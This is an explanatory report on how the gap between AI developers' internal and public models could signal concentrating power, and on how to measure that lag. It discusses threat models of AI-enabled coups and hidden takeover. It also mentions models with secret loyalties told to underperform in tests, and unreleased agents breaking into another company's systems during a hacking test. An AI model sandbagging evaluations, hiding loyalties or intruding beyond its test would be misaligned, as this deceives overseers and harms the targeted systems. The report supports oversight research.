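# The gap between internal and public AI capabilities as an indicator of concentrating power

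## What is the gap between internal and public AI models?

Companies that build AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, use them in-house before anyone else can, and the models they keep back are often better than the ones they sell. When OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released GPT-5 in early August 2025, it already had another model, which it had not released, that could do mathematics at the level of a gold medallist in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known maths contest for school pupils. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by the policy researchers Delaney and Acharya (2025), presents this case as typical, saying that the models behind the well-known products each spend months inside their companies before release and that some important models may never be released.

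Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced the mathematics result in July 2025 in a thread preserved by the blogger Simon Willison. The model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad. Three former medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. The total was 35 points out of 42, which is gold level. Only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. Wei called it an experimental research model and said OpenAI did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Part of the reason was ordinary product work. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said public releases now have "high requirements for level of polish", as The Decoder reported. The lead did not last long. By 27 November the Chinese company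 DeepSeek had published a specialist mathematics model that anyone could download and that also reached gold level on the 2025 problems when given enough computing power, as Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (2025).

An internal model is one that staff or systems inside a developer or a government can use but the general public cannot. A public model is one that anyone can use, subject to ordinary terms, payment and safeguards. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the best internal model and the best public model on a given date. The calendar lag is the time between an ability first existing internally and becoming publicly available. For gold-medal mathematics, the lag was about four months, counting from OpenAI's announcement to DeepSeek's release. This figure is rough because OpenAI had the ability before announcing it, and another public model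 may have had it before DeepSeek's.

In late 2026, the leading laboratories still hold unreleased models stronger than any they sell. Researchers who want to track this gap mostly worry about power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others that existing checks can no longer contest. They are particularly concerned about exclusive access, where a small group can use powerful AI abilities that others cannot use or match. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) urges companies and governments to plan above all for two threats, undetected accumulation of power and loss of control over the AI itself.

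### From training to general release

Most models go through several stages between the first training run and release to ordinary customers. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of those stages for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

A model is in development while a company is still training and testing it. Internal deployment starts when the model does real work for the company, such as writing its code or running its experiments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) draws the line at the point where a system is "performing tasks, and generating value", but only inside the organisation that built it. The line is less clear in practice, because a company can keep adjusting a model that its staff already rely on and has no release date by which it must finish.

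Astra produced notable results well before its release. At the start of August, OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten long-standing mathematics problems, each costing about $2,000 in model usage, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities defines this level, roughly, as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding the model. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, monitored every use of it as an agent (a model that takes actions by itself), and planned tests with government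 agencies and outside safety organisations.

So safety work can slow the internal stages as well as the public one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also stopped certain training runs for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but another unreleased model was. OpenAI has never publicly named that model, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company has since deactivated it, so it was only ever used internally.

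OpenAI also gave its own staff access to Astra in stages. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits, and a version that failed could not advance. Staff could use the model more widely as a coding agent only after a subsequent period of restricted use.

The last steps went quickly. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra would come out soon, with its most advanced hacking abilities going at first to a small group of testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went to a limited set of organisations two days later, with paying customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days". In a restricted release like this, selected outside organisations have access but the general public does not. This stage was very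 short for Astra's ordinary abilities, as business customers and Pro subscribers on the $100 or $200 monthly plans began to receive the model a day later, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

Astra's delays came mostly from safety testing and building safeguards. Other models are delayed for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. Serving a model to hundreds of millions of people takes far more hardware than serving it to a few thousand employees. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed a lack of capacity in August 2025, saying, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them."

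Strategy is the reason for the gap that bears most on power. AI R&D automation means using AI models to do the research and engineering that produce better ones, and a company with a model good at this has an obvious motive not to sell it to competitors. Delaney and Acharya mention a mild early example, a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and kept for its own engineers. Stix and colleagues expect the motive to grow. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are these companies' scarcest and most expensive staff, a company may gain far more from using the model itself than from selling access. They also point to Safe Superintelligence, a company that has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, every model it builds before then will stay internal.

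An outsider usually cannot tell which of these reasons applies. OpenAI's mathematics model, for example, fits the polish and strategic explanations about equally well.

### One model in several versions

"Internal" and "public" are the two ends of a range of access levels, and the same underlying model can be available at several levels at once. When Astra was released to paying customers, its advanced hacking abilities were still available only to a few testers.

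Safeguards account for much of the difference. Developers train the version they sell to refuse harmful requests, then add filters and usage rules. Kwon and Casper write that, internally, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. The internal version may also have better tools. A customer's chatbot cannot change the company's production systems, but an internal research system might be allowed to edit experimental code, start training runs or call on other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite its standing instructions.

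It is unclear how common all this is. Stix and colleagues said in 2025 that there was no public evidence about which tools and permissions internal systems have, and they presented their own list as plausible possibilities. Internal use is also not always subject to looser controls. With Astra, OpenAI first set up monitoring for misaligned behaviour inside the company, then modelled the monitoring for customers on it.

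The third difference is computing power. Many current models do better when they use more of it on a question, for example by working on several attempts in parallel. In 2026 OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 and a more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro, which it describes as the same underlying model in a setting that uses parallel computing in this way. A developer can presumably use more computing power internally than any setting it sells allows. Published scores can also obscure the gap. OpenAI's exploit-writing results for Astra came from the version with special cybersecurity access, and the company noted that they did not reflect the default version. Anyone who took those scores as a measure of the public model would have underestimated the gap.

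Public access to models varies too. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can actually use it. For example, anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it on one's own machines takes at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000, not including the server. Access also depends on location, so a model can be public in California but unavailable in Berlin. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined models and products that reached Europe late or not at all, and found nine cases where the main cause was something other than regulation, such as limited computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product.

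Researchers disagree about which models count as internal, because a company can use the same model internally that it offers to the public. Stix and colleagues count only systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately rejects that restriction. It counts any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a company, meaning work that shapes its AI research or core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. This definition suits the paper's aim of finding out what dangerous jobs AI is doing inside companies. Measuring the gap requires the exclusive definition, because the gap is what insiders have and outsiders lack. But the paper's objection shows that the exclusive definition can overlook a model that is internal for practical purposes,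 such as one that a company already sells but runs with tools, permissions and computing that no customer can buy.

### Why a test of one model cannot show the gap

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually by scoring it on a set of tasks. One common result is the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated GPT-5's time horizon at around two hours on software tasks. The result depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and computing that testers use to get a model's best performance.

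Even if METR's figure for GPT-5 was exactly right, it could not show that OpenAI had an internal model that was better at mathematics. Measuring the gap requires testing both the internal and the public model on the same test, with similar elicitation, at about the same date. A result for the internal model alone is not enough either. If a company's internal model has a time horizon of twenty hours, the public has nearly the same thing if the best public model manages eighteen, but the company has something very few people can match if the best public model manages only five.

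Developers publish most of their test results when they release a model, and by then its successor may already exist. On 28 August 2026, days before Astra came out, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused, as part of its work on future versions of the model. The tests published with Astra could not cover those versions. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model shortly before release also fails to catch misbehaviour during training or while staff are using the model. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

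Finally, the best internal model and the best public model may belong to different companies. A developer that compares only its own internal and public models could miss that a competitor has just released something better than both, in which case the public is not behind. For these reasons, the gap has to be an ecosystem-level indicator, measured across the whole field over time.

### Other gaps that are easy to confuse with this one

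Most of the gaps that people who follow AI discuss are between public models. One example is the gap between open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but people can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. A closed model can be public, as GPT-5 was. Even if open-weight models caught up with public closed models, laboratories could still have something much stronger in private.

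The gap between companies can also change independently of the gap between internal and public models. If two developers have equally good internal models but sell only year-old versions, neither leads the other, but the public is a year behind both. Conversely, one developer could be far ahead of the rest but release each model as soon as it works. That lead is a serious problem for its rivals, but there is almost no gap between internal and public models, and anyone who can pay can use the best AI available.

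Comparisons between countries, usually the United States and China, mostly rest on released models, since those are the ones outsiders can test. These comparisons can overstate or understate a country's lead if its developers hold back more or less than the other country's. A national lead also doesn't show what the country's own public can use. Two or three laboratories could have the strongest AI in the world while everyone else in the country worked with models that a foreign competitor had already matched.

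## Why might a widening gap warn that power is concentrating?

If a company or government has a model well ahead of anything the public can use, the people in charge of it could use it to gain power, for example by breaking into computer systems, planning political strategy, persuading people or building an even better model. Outsiders would not be able to see how far ahead those people were, and would have nothing as good to resist them with. As a result, courts, regulators, competitors and voters would gradually lose the ability to rein them in.

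A widening gap would concentrate power only if several conditions hold. The lead has to be large, and it has to be in abilities that bring power. A private lead in olympiad mathematics, for example, would not help anyone take over a country. The lead also has to last long enough for someone to use it before outsiders find out or catch up. Existing institutions have to be slow or weak enough for a better AI to overcome them. We can measure how large the gap is and how long it lasts, but the other conditions depend on arguments about what people could do with such a lead.

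### What exclusive access would allow

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, sets out those arguments most fully. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to turn up for work, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. The paper also covers the risks from AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader and from systems with secret loyalties, but both are most dangerous once governments and armies rely on AI. Exclusive access to advanced AI could be dangerous before that happens.

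The argument concerns the gap, and not just how good the best model is, because exclusive access matters most. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same powerful AI, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. For example, an attacker with a superb hacking model would face defenders who had already used the same model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

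The paper describes several ways a group with exclusive access to advanced AI could gain power. A group with far better hacking ability than anyone else might find flaws in many military systems at once and take control of drones or robots, though this assumes that the army has many robots running without human operators. The group might also break into officers' communications and make a coup look as if it had already succeeded. A coup doesn't need much force if nobody else steps in. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981.

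A leader could use a huge AI workforce to gain power through strategy and persuasion, without weapons. It could help them win elections by wide margins, spread targeted disinformation and find legal loopholes in the limits on their office. A company would have an extra advantage, because its internal model can use data that customers' models can't access. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that has full access to users' behaviour and analyses their emotional responses and social connections to keep them engaged. But Forethought admits it isn't clear how much better than humans AI could become at politics.

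All of this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, which Forethought considered far beyond the models of early 2025. That assumption has looked much less remote for hacking since OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra, but the political routes remain more speculative.

### Concentration between projects and within them

Forethought describes two ways access could narrow. One is between AI projects, as fewer organisations remain at the frontier. Costs are rising (the paper cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027), and a government might merge several projects into one for security. A project with a big enough lead could also try to keep it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them. The public would then depend on the few remaining projects to share their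 best models, and Forethought expects them to share the most dangerous abilities late or never.

A gap in access can also open within a project. In 2025, many employees could use their company's strongest models, but Forethought expects companies to restrict this access as models become more dangerous. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored use, arguing that monitoring slows work down or creates legal risk, and a head of state could cite national security. Senior people also influence how a company divides its computing power, so they could give their own projects more of it. If AI then replaced most of the research staff, the strongest model might have only a few human users.

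The gap between internal and public models doesn't show how many people inside a company can use the internal ones. If a company keeps a model from the public for six months, the gap is the same size whether five thousand employees are using the model or only five executives are. The second case is much more worrying, because five thousand people include many who might object or talk to a journalist. The gap can therefore indicate that an organisation is getting further ahead of everyone else, but it doesn't reveal a struggle over who controls the organisation.

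### How an advantage could stay hidden

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a scenario in which power concentrates inside a company unnoticed. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may not intend any wrongdoing at first, but perhaps they use the model for a slightly wider range of tasks each month, until they are using it to pursue their own ends. Corporate wrongdoing usually requires helpers and leaves a paper trail, but here the model could write the persuasive material, look for people's psychological weaknesses and plan the operation.

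The scenario could end in a deliberate coup. The company could also gain political power gradually, without anyone deciding to seize it, as a government comes to depend on its AI for critical work.

Stix and colleagues call this accumulation of power both undetected and unconstrained. It might go undetected because outsiders have mostly followed AI progress through hardware they can count, such as chips and data centres. Progress from better software on the same machines would give them much less to count. It might go unconstrained because regulators work at human speed and employees lose their leverage when AI can do their jobs. This is all hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues present no evidence that anyone at an AI company has done it.

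Secrecy on this scale would be hard to maintain. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists the common objections. Employees might leak, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and the computing and energy involved would be difficult to hide. To train its next model, a company might also need many customers using an up-to-date one. I would not give these objections equal weight, since a satellite photograph of a data centre shows that a company has a lot of computing power but not what it is doing with it. Leaks are a better safeguard, at least while many people know about the work.

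 Foreign spies might discover the secret and keep it to themselves.

The argument holds even if outsiders know that a stronger model exists. People outside OpenAI knew about its unreleased mathematics model but couldn't use it. Outsiders could also badly underestimate a model they know about. For example, Forethought points out that leaders could instruct a secretly loyal model to underperform in tests.

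*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 note on the AI Futures blog, says that people learn what AI can do largely by using it. When the best models stay inside companies, the public and most officials form their views from weaker ones and may not act until it is too late. The note argues that giving access to a few selected partners probably would not help much, because most of the benefit comes from broad use.

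### The research feedback loop

A private lead of a few months might not matter much if it stayed the same size. The main reason to expect it to grow is AI R&D automation. A company uses its best internal model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This produces a better model sooner than human researchers could alone. The company then uses the better model for this research, which speeds up work on the next one.

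Companies are openly trying to use AI to build better AI. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". They also report that Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that by September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI was already improving the next generation of AI across the industry.

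Stix and colleagues roughly calculate how much AI systems that do research could speed up progress. They start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, meaning that training a model to a given standard takes a third of the computing it took a year earlier. If AI systems raised this to a ninefold gain each year, efficiency would triple in six months, because two triplings make a ninefold gain. A year of progress at the old pace would then take half a year. The ninefold rate is an illustrative assumption, and the calculation holds it constant, whereas in a real feedback loop each new model might raise it again.

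By the same arithmetic, the gap can widen even if the public stays the same number of months behind. With a six-month lag, the internal model is about 1.7 times (the square root of 3) as efficient as the public one at the old pace of progress, and 3 times as efficient at the faster pace. Efficiency is only one part of ability, but the same lag produces a larger gap in anything else that improves faster than before.

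Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. Forethought compares this to the difference between GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for a page, and ChatGPT. A four-month release delay could then leave public models about three years of progress behind internal ones. This is one researcher's forecast about a situation that nobody has observed, and progress could also slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

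The loop matters for control as well as speed, because whoever directs the internal model also influences its successors. Forethought worries that an executive could have one generation of AI build secret loyalties into the next, and that auditors with weaker AI would fail to find them. The important decisions would have been made long before the public could use and examine one of the successors.

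### Why the gap might widen by default

Companies could prevent much of this by continuing to release their best models promptly. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that companies will have less and less reason to do so.

Releasing a model is a lot of work. A company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model to do things that customers want but AI research doesn't require, such as designing slides. All this takes time and people away from the feedback loop, and the faster the loop runs, the more progress the company loses with each week of delay. Patel also expects releases to cause political trouble. Once AI can do whole white-collar jobs, which he thinks is a year or two away, each release will threaten more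 people's work and may provoke a government reaction, whereas research behind closed doors attracts much less anger.

Meanwhile the benefits of release shrink. A company that expects to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, stands to earn much more by getting there first than by selling a little more of its current model. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the figures Patel uses to support this, which come from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates that over 70% of Anthropic's computing goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude.

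If those numbers are right, Anthropic already uses less than half of its computing power to serve customers. Heavy internal use does not show that the gap has widened, because employees could be using the same models as customers.

Some researchers share Patel's expectation. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant described a middle course, in which a company never releases its largest model but uses it to train cheaper ones for sale. The company would then keep launching products while the gap grew.

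Competition is the strongest pressure against a widening gap. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* says that companies had come to release models fairly soon after training and testing them, largely because of their rivals. The interviewees also mentioned leaks, a culture of boasting and the need for revenue. Patel's argument is mainly about a later period, when a leading company no longer has to sell to customers to fund its research.

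Even if the leading company withholds its best models, its rivals might keep releasing theirs to win customers and investors. The gap could then be no larger than the leader's advantage over the best of those rivals. The public would fall far behind only if one company pulled far ahead of the others or all the strongest companies held back their best models. Patel wants a rule linking internal use to public release partly because he doesn't trust the companies' incentives to prevent this.

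### Ability is not power

Even if the gap widens, the people with the better model still need computing power to run it, money to act on its advice, and other people or machines to carry out its plans. A model might design an excellent weapon, but somebody has to build it. It might write a brilliant legal argument that a judge rejects. A wide gap in test scores therefore shows only that somebody has a potential source of power.

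Competing companies can also limit what each does with its internal models. If three companies have equally good ones, each can defend itself against the others, and perhaps expose any misuse, even while the public is far behind all three. Forethought thinks the danger is considerably greater with a single leading project, but it still sees a serious risk with several, because executives or officials could misuse their positions in any of them. The companies would also be checking each other to protect their own interests, which may differ from the public's.

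A lead may also be short. Forethought notes that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, so less wealthy groups can often match a frontier model one to two years later. Such a short lead would be much less worrying if taking power took a decade, but the feedback loop could make even a one-year lead decisive.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think society will change more slowly than the technology because the pace depends mostly on how fast people and organisations can adapt. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute,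 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, a lead of several months leaves little time to turn better AI into control over anything. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is close to the opposite of Patel's forecast.

But the delays they describe apply mainly when other people have to adopt or approve something. A hospital has to decide to use a new drug, but a hacker doesn't need the target's agreement. Research inside an AI company needs no customers and, for the most part, no regulator's permission, and a software improvement can take effect as soon as someone installs it. Slow institutions can also make the problem worse, because a legislature that takes years to adapt to AI will take years to respond to someone misusing it.

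It is less certain whether the research loop escapes these delays. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that AI can't yet run a laboratory by itself. However, a company can speed up its research without fully automating it, and plenty of AI research has results that are easy to check, such as whether a change makes training cheaper. Outside researchers also generally can't test a company's internal models, which may do better.

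In Asterisk's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked how well training on easily collected data, including data from internal deployment, carries over to messy real-world tasks such as booking flights. If it carries over well, a company could develop broadly powerful AI with little outside contact. If it carries over badly, a company that stopped serving customers would miss much of what its models needed to learn, and its private lead would be mostly in skills they can practise in-house. Those skills include hacking and AI research, so a widening gap in either would be worrying in both cases. A wide gap in political persuasion is harder to imagine without a lot of practice on the public.

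## What should a gap indicator record, and in what units?

Anyone building an indicator of the gap has to choose whose models to compare, which abilities to test, what scale to use and how long a difference must last before it counts as a warning. Existing plans for monitoring AI leave most of these choices open because they were designed mainly to measure something else.

### What existing proposals would measure

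After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up a list of research priorities for AI safety. They want more research on monitoring the whole AI field. They also worry that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI internally, which could leave the people in charge struggling to understand the oversight. Measuring the gap first requires knowing that an internal system exists and what work it does, but that knowledge doesn't reveal how much better the system is than anything the public can use. The contributors estimate a different lag, between open-weight models and the best closed ones, at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

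Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, come closer. Their review for RAND, a research organisation, covers methods of forecasting when AI will match people at most valuable work. AI models did most of the drafting, under the researchers' direction. If AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s, they argue, annual assessments will be too slow, so governments should follow several leading indicators in real time, such as time horizons, scores on privately held tests, and AI researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They also want triggers that force a rethink of plans that assume slow progress, such as AI finishing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

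Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant sign that a rapid jump in ability may be coming. They want the leading companies to track it internally in a standard format, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be much less accurate. They expect companies to be somewhat reluctant, since a company that was the only one measuring this might help its competitors or attract regulators. These figures would show how fast the gap could grow but not how wide it is, because a company could automate nearly all its research and still release every model as soon as it worked.

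Another group of researchers has proposed a composite index of how AI shifts power between companies, governments, civil society and others. They draw on the United Nations' Human Development Index and the index that competition authorities use for market concentration. Their index would cover an actor's resources, its means of influencing others, how much of their behaviour it can affect and how likely it is to succeed. A private lead in AI would count as one of the resources. So far the researchers have worked out the concept, the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on building indices, and they would leave the final choice of indicators to a panel of experts. They also repeat an old warning against treating power as if it were only resources. Anyone who used a gap indicator by itself as a measure of power would be making that mistake.

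No regularly published indicator appears to measure the gap. The best-known series on AI ability, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers public models, and METR's policy is to publish an estimate only after a model becomes public. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers public models. METR has examined evidence from inside one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have a decent record of public capabilities but lack the record of internal capabilities that they need to measure the gap.

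### Which models to compare

The capability gap is the internal score minus the public score, so it depends a good deal on whose scores are used. Suppose Company A has an internal model with a time horizon of 40 hours and sells one with a horizon of 20 hours. Company B has an internal model with a horizon of 30 hours and sells one with a horizon of 27 hours.

| Comparison | Horizons | Ratio | What it measures |
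|---|---|---|---|
| A's internal model and A's public model | 40 and 20 hours | 2.0 | How much A is holding back |
| The best internal model and the best public model from anyone | 40 and 27 hours | 1.5 | How far the public is behind the best-equipped insiders |
| A's internal model and B's internal model | 40 and 30 hours | 1.3 | How far A is ahead of its rival |

The table uses ratios because time horizons tend to grow by doubling. Subtraction still works if the score is the number of doublings. Measured this way, A's internal model is one doubling ahead of A's public model, but only 0.57 of a doubling ahead of B's.

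Suppose B had released its 27-hour model only yesterday, and the best public model until then was A's. The field's ratio would have fallen overnight from 2 to 1.5, while A's own ratio stayed at 2. Anyone watching only A's ratio would have missed that the public was now much better off. Missing an increase in the field's ratio is worse. If B's internal model had a horizon of 60 hours instead of 30, the field's ratio would be 2.2, and even an honest report from A could not reveal it.

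For power concentration, the main figure should be the one for the whole field. The indicator should also compare rivals' internal models, because a lone leader is more dangerous than one of several equals. Each developer's own ratio is useful too, because a company can calculate it without competitors' help and it shows who could narrow the gap by releasing a model.

Each comparison can cover overall ability or one domain at a time. METR mostly tests software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An overall score can hide a lead in the abilities that matter most. If an index averaged ten abilities equally and a company was 20 points ahead in hacking but level in the other nine, the index would show a lead of 2 points.

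GPT-6 Astra was released without its most advanced hacking abilities, which left an uneven gap between internal and public capabilities. An indicator that recorded hacking separately would have shown that this part of the gap stayed open. It would also need to distinguish restricted release from public release, or access for a few dozen organisations could look like access for everyone.

Splitting the indicator into many domains leaves fewer tests for each, and with twenty domains, one will probably jump by chance. A reasonable compromise would be to report an overall score plus scores for a few abilities that bear directly on power, such as hacking and AI research.

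### Measuring the gap in months

Calendar lag can be measured backwards or forwards. The backward lag is the time since an internal model first reached the level of today's best public model. The forward lag is the time until a public model reaches the level of today's best internal one, and nobody can know it until that happens.

Suppose the best internal model had a time horizon of 10 hours in January, 20 in April and 40 in July, and that the best public model reached 10 hours in July. July's backward lag is six months. If the public gets a 40-hour model the following March, July's forward lag will prove to be eight months.

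The backward lag has a serious weakness as a warning because it can miss a leap in internal capability. If the internal model had leapt to 400 hours in July instead of 40, the backward lag would still be six months, because it depends only on when insiders passed the 10-hour mark. The capability gap would show the leap immediately if somebody tested the internal model. The forward lag would also show it, but perhaps years late.

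The lower bound on a forward lag rises until a public model matches the internal level. If no public model has matched July's internal level by November, July's forward lag is at least four months. If a developer never releases a model and nobody else matches it, the lower bound keeps rising.

### What a month is worth

A lag in months says little about ability unless we know how fast ability is growing. Suppose an ability doubles every d months, inside companies and in public alike, and that the public is L months behind. If the internal model has a time horizon of H × 2^(t/d) at month t, the public model has the horizon that insiders had L months earlier, which is H × 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing the first expression by the second cancels H and t and leaves:

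ratio of internal to public ability = 2^(L/d)

METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months. By early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised data, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. With a three-month lag, the formula gives a ratio of about 1.35 at the old pace and 1.78 at the new one. If the public model had a time horizon of 20 hours, the internal model's would be about 27 hours at the old pace and 36 hours at the new one.

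The formula can also convert a ratio into a lag, which is d times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. In the two-company example, the field's ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a lag of about two months at today's pace and about four at the old one.

All this assumes that internal and public models improve at the same rate. If the research feedback loop starts, internal models will improve faster and the two lags will differ. If internal ability doubles every three months and public ability every four, the ratio between them doubles once a year. When the internal model is twice as good as the public one, the backward lag is three months, because insiders had today's public level one internal doubling ago. The forward lag is four months if public models keep improving at the same rate. A forward lag that is consistently longer than the backward lag for the same date is therefore a sign that public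 models are falling further behind.

There is still a good case for preferring months. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. One more point on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, might reflect a tiny improvement or a huge one. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually rank models correctly. But if they provide only a ranking, the difference between two scores has no clear meaning.

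Measuring a lag requires only knowing which models perform better, not by how much. The backward lag depends on when an internal model first did at least as well as today's public model, regardless of how many points separate them now. Months are also easy to explain to a legislator. On measurement alone, I think months are the better unit.

But people who worry about concentrated power care about what insiders can do that others can't, and a lag in months is a poor measure of this when the pace of progress changes. The public could be two years behind and lack almost nothing if progress had nearly stopped, while a three-week lag might give insiders a decisive advantage in hacking if progress were very fast. An indicator should record both the lag and the scores used to calculate it, so that readers can redo the calculation when the pace changes. Lewis's objection is also less damaging when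 somebody can describe the gap concretely, for example by listing kinds of task that the internal model usually completes and the public one usually fails.

### Borrowing from studies of open-weight models

Researchers have already measured a similar lag, between open-weight models and closed ones, and a gap indicator could borrow their methods.

The research group Epoch AI measured the gap between closed and open-weight models by charting the ability of the best model of each kind over time. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the lag in time, and the vertical distance is the gap in ability. In data running to autumn 2025, the lag averaged three and a half months, with a 90% confidence interval of about one month to just over five. The gap in ability averaged 7 points on Epoch's own index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, with an interval of 0 to 14. The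 gap varied over time, and it closed completely at one point in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored level with the best closed model.

Epoch AI counts one model as having caught up with another when the difference between their scores isn't statistically significant, since every score is an estimate. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 against GPT-4's 126, and Epoch treated it as having caught up after about 14 months. Under a stricter rule, the measured gap would have been longer because of a one-point difference that may have been noise.

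A more recent analysis used 17 benchmarks. On most of them, the researchers set a threshold every five percentage points and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed it to when an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months. From about 110 of these measurements, the researchers estimated the current lag at 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public ones.

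The difference is probably because developers of open-weight models have trained on public questions or similar material. An indicator built on public tests could therefore understate how far the public is behind the frontier, so private questions are safer.

The researchers dated each lag to the day the open-weight model caught up, which makes it a backward lag. This was sensible, because open-weight models have not yet reached many of the thresholds that closed models have crossed. The current value of a forward lag would include only the gaps that had closed quickly, so it would look too short.

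They also excluded thresholds where a major model had never taken the test and would probably have changed the result. Applied to internal models, that rule would exclude nearly everything, because outsiders usually don't know when an internal model first had an ability or how well it scored. A closed model, by contrast, has a public release date, and anyone can pay to test it. Companies could cheaply provide the missing data by running an agreed set of private tests at regular intervals and keeping a dated log of the results, even if they handed over the log only later.

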